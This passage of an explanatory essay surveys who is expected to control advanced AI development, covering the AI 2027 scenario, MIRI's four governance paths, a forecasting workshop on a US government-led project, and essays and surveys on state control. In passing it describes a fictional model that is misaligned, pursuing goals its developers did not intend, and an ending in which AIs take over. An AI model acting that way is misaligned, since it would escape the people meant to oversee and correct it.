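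Even one run of an exercise can reveal a problem that planners had overlooked. If players try to use an emergency power and find that nobody can, officials can investigate whether the same is true of the real power.

### Who decides in the written scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research until it leads the world. After a whistleblower reveals signs that its best model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, the White House puts officials on a committee with the company's leaders. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest, much as OpenAI's staff did after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

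The committee then has to decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending it continues, and the AIs eventually take over. In the other it slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from rival companies to OpenBrain. Chipmakers supply the hardware in both endings but make none of the main decisions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, described four broad paths for AI development in its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The paths differ mostly in who controls development.

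| Scenario | Main deciders |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A joint company and government committee, then the AIs |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same committee, with help from the president |
| MIRI's Off Switch and Halt | Governments acting together to restrict dangerous AI |
| MIRI's US National Project | The US government |
| MIRI's Light-Touch World | Private developers, with little regulation |
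| MIRI's Threat of Sabotage | Rival states that disrupt one another's projects |

The path MIRI favours, the first of its four, would require governments to know where advanced chips are and to be able to restrict their use. Chip firms would therefore be important in carrying out a decision that others made. A chip firm's refusal to sell does not decide the outcome in any of the six scenarios. But neither *AI 2027* nor MIRI explores a world in which Nvidia or TSMC tries to set conditions on AI development, so this is no more evidence against chip firms making consequential decisions than their absence from the games is.

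The authors' aims also affect who makes the decisions in these scenarios. MIRI's agenda compares strategies that governments might adopt, so governments have large roles in it. RAND has published scenarios that assume different degrees of centralisation in AGI's development and ownership, and therefore different numbers of deciders, to examine what each arrangement would mean for the United States.

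Scenarios are more useful for checking whether a proposed decision is possible. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, planned to use this test in a second scenario about what the US government should do. Someone proposing a national pause, for instance, has to explain who persuades the president, which agency gives the order and why developers comply. A writer can still make a weak plan succeed by giving everyone convenient motives, so the test works best when a critic writes some of the characters.

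### The probability of a US government project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, held in 2025. The organisers knew of no earlier probability estimates on the subject that used structured forecasting methods or specialist knowledge of the US government. Of the 26 people invited, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part.

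The organisers asked about the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development, and also acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

On average, participants gave this a 34 percent chance. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90 percent confident contained the best possible estimate, and these averaged 11 to 61 percent.

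| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation partway through a private project | 4% |
| One private lab under legal compulsion | 3% |

Participants put only a 7 percent chance on the two most coercive forms. They thought nationalisation had little political support and might drive employees to resign, and that compulsion would be unnecessary because companies were already trying to build such a system.

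The 4 percent figure is not the chance that the government ever takes over a developer. The organisers would have counted a company as a government lab if officials seized it before its decisive project began. They would not have counted a seizure after the model was finished as a government-led project.

The other 66 percent includes cases in which the government would have considerable influence, so it is not the chance that companies will decide freely. In one, the president receives daily reports on a training run and has the power to stop it, but lets it continue. In another, the law makes companies hand over finished models. The workshop's results are therefore compatible with both strong and weak official control of private developers.

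The organisers showed participants what share of 35 earlier technological projects the US government had led. The share was 78 percent for very expensive projects, 57 percent for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, and 23 percent for historically important AI models. With all five categories weighted equally, the organisers' statistical tool gave 59 percent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of this history, but most made only small changes, and the group stayed well below 59 percent.

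That caution seems reasonable, because private investors had little reason to fund many of the expensive projects of the past, whereas companies are already spending enormous sums on AI. Three participants also thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it. The US interventions of 2026 fit that view because they concerned finished models, but they cannot confirm or refute a forecast about 2035.

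Participants gave, on average, a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16 percent chance of military or intelligence control overall. This figure is rough because participants who expected a government project may have differed from the others on which agency would run it.

Other forecasts vary widely. In 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI at 13 percent, according to the workshop report. This is lower than the workshop's estimate, but Metaculus users were forecasting a different technology under a different definition, so the two groups may not have disagreed. Aschenbrenner predicts a government project with far more confidence than either group.

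### Control without nationalisation

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation but has already begun a "soft" version. It predicts that officials will first seek information about models, then a say in who may use them, and then closer integration with military and intelligence work. They would consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis struck.

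The essay says four developments could speed this up: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. It also suggests that cloud companies could become almost like regulators, since Amazon helped prompt the suspension of Claude Fable 5. That would add a decision-maker that neither the RAND exercises nor *AI 2027* treats separately.

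The essay predicts that the Chinese state will steer developers without seizing them, because a takeover might slow their work and drive away their best engineers. This prediction is more specific than the claim that Beijing has the power to nationalise a company, and it would be wrong if China took over a leading developer without a crisis.

The essay gives no probabilities, and "soft nationalisation" is too broad a term to make a good forecast, since it could cover anything from voluntary testing to a government veto over every release. The workshop's definition is much narrower, but it leaves out most of the forms of control that the essay presents as likely.

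### What surveys ask about control

Surveys rarely separate who people expect to make the main decisions about advanced AI from who they trust. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI in the public's interest. People may trust university researchers and still expect companies to do the work, so the result is weak evidence of who they thought would be in charge.

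For a report published in 2023, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most technology-aided decisions about their lives. Fifty-six percent said no and 44 percent said yes. The experts were not a random sample. Many who said no may have meant that companies or governments would have control instead of users.

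A useful survey would have to specify which decision it is about, because the same respondent could reasonably expect the president to decide which countries can buy chips and a developer's chief executive to decide whether to stop a training run.
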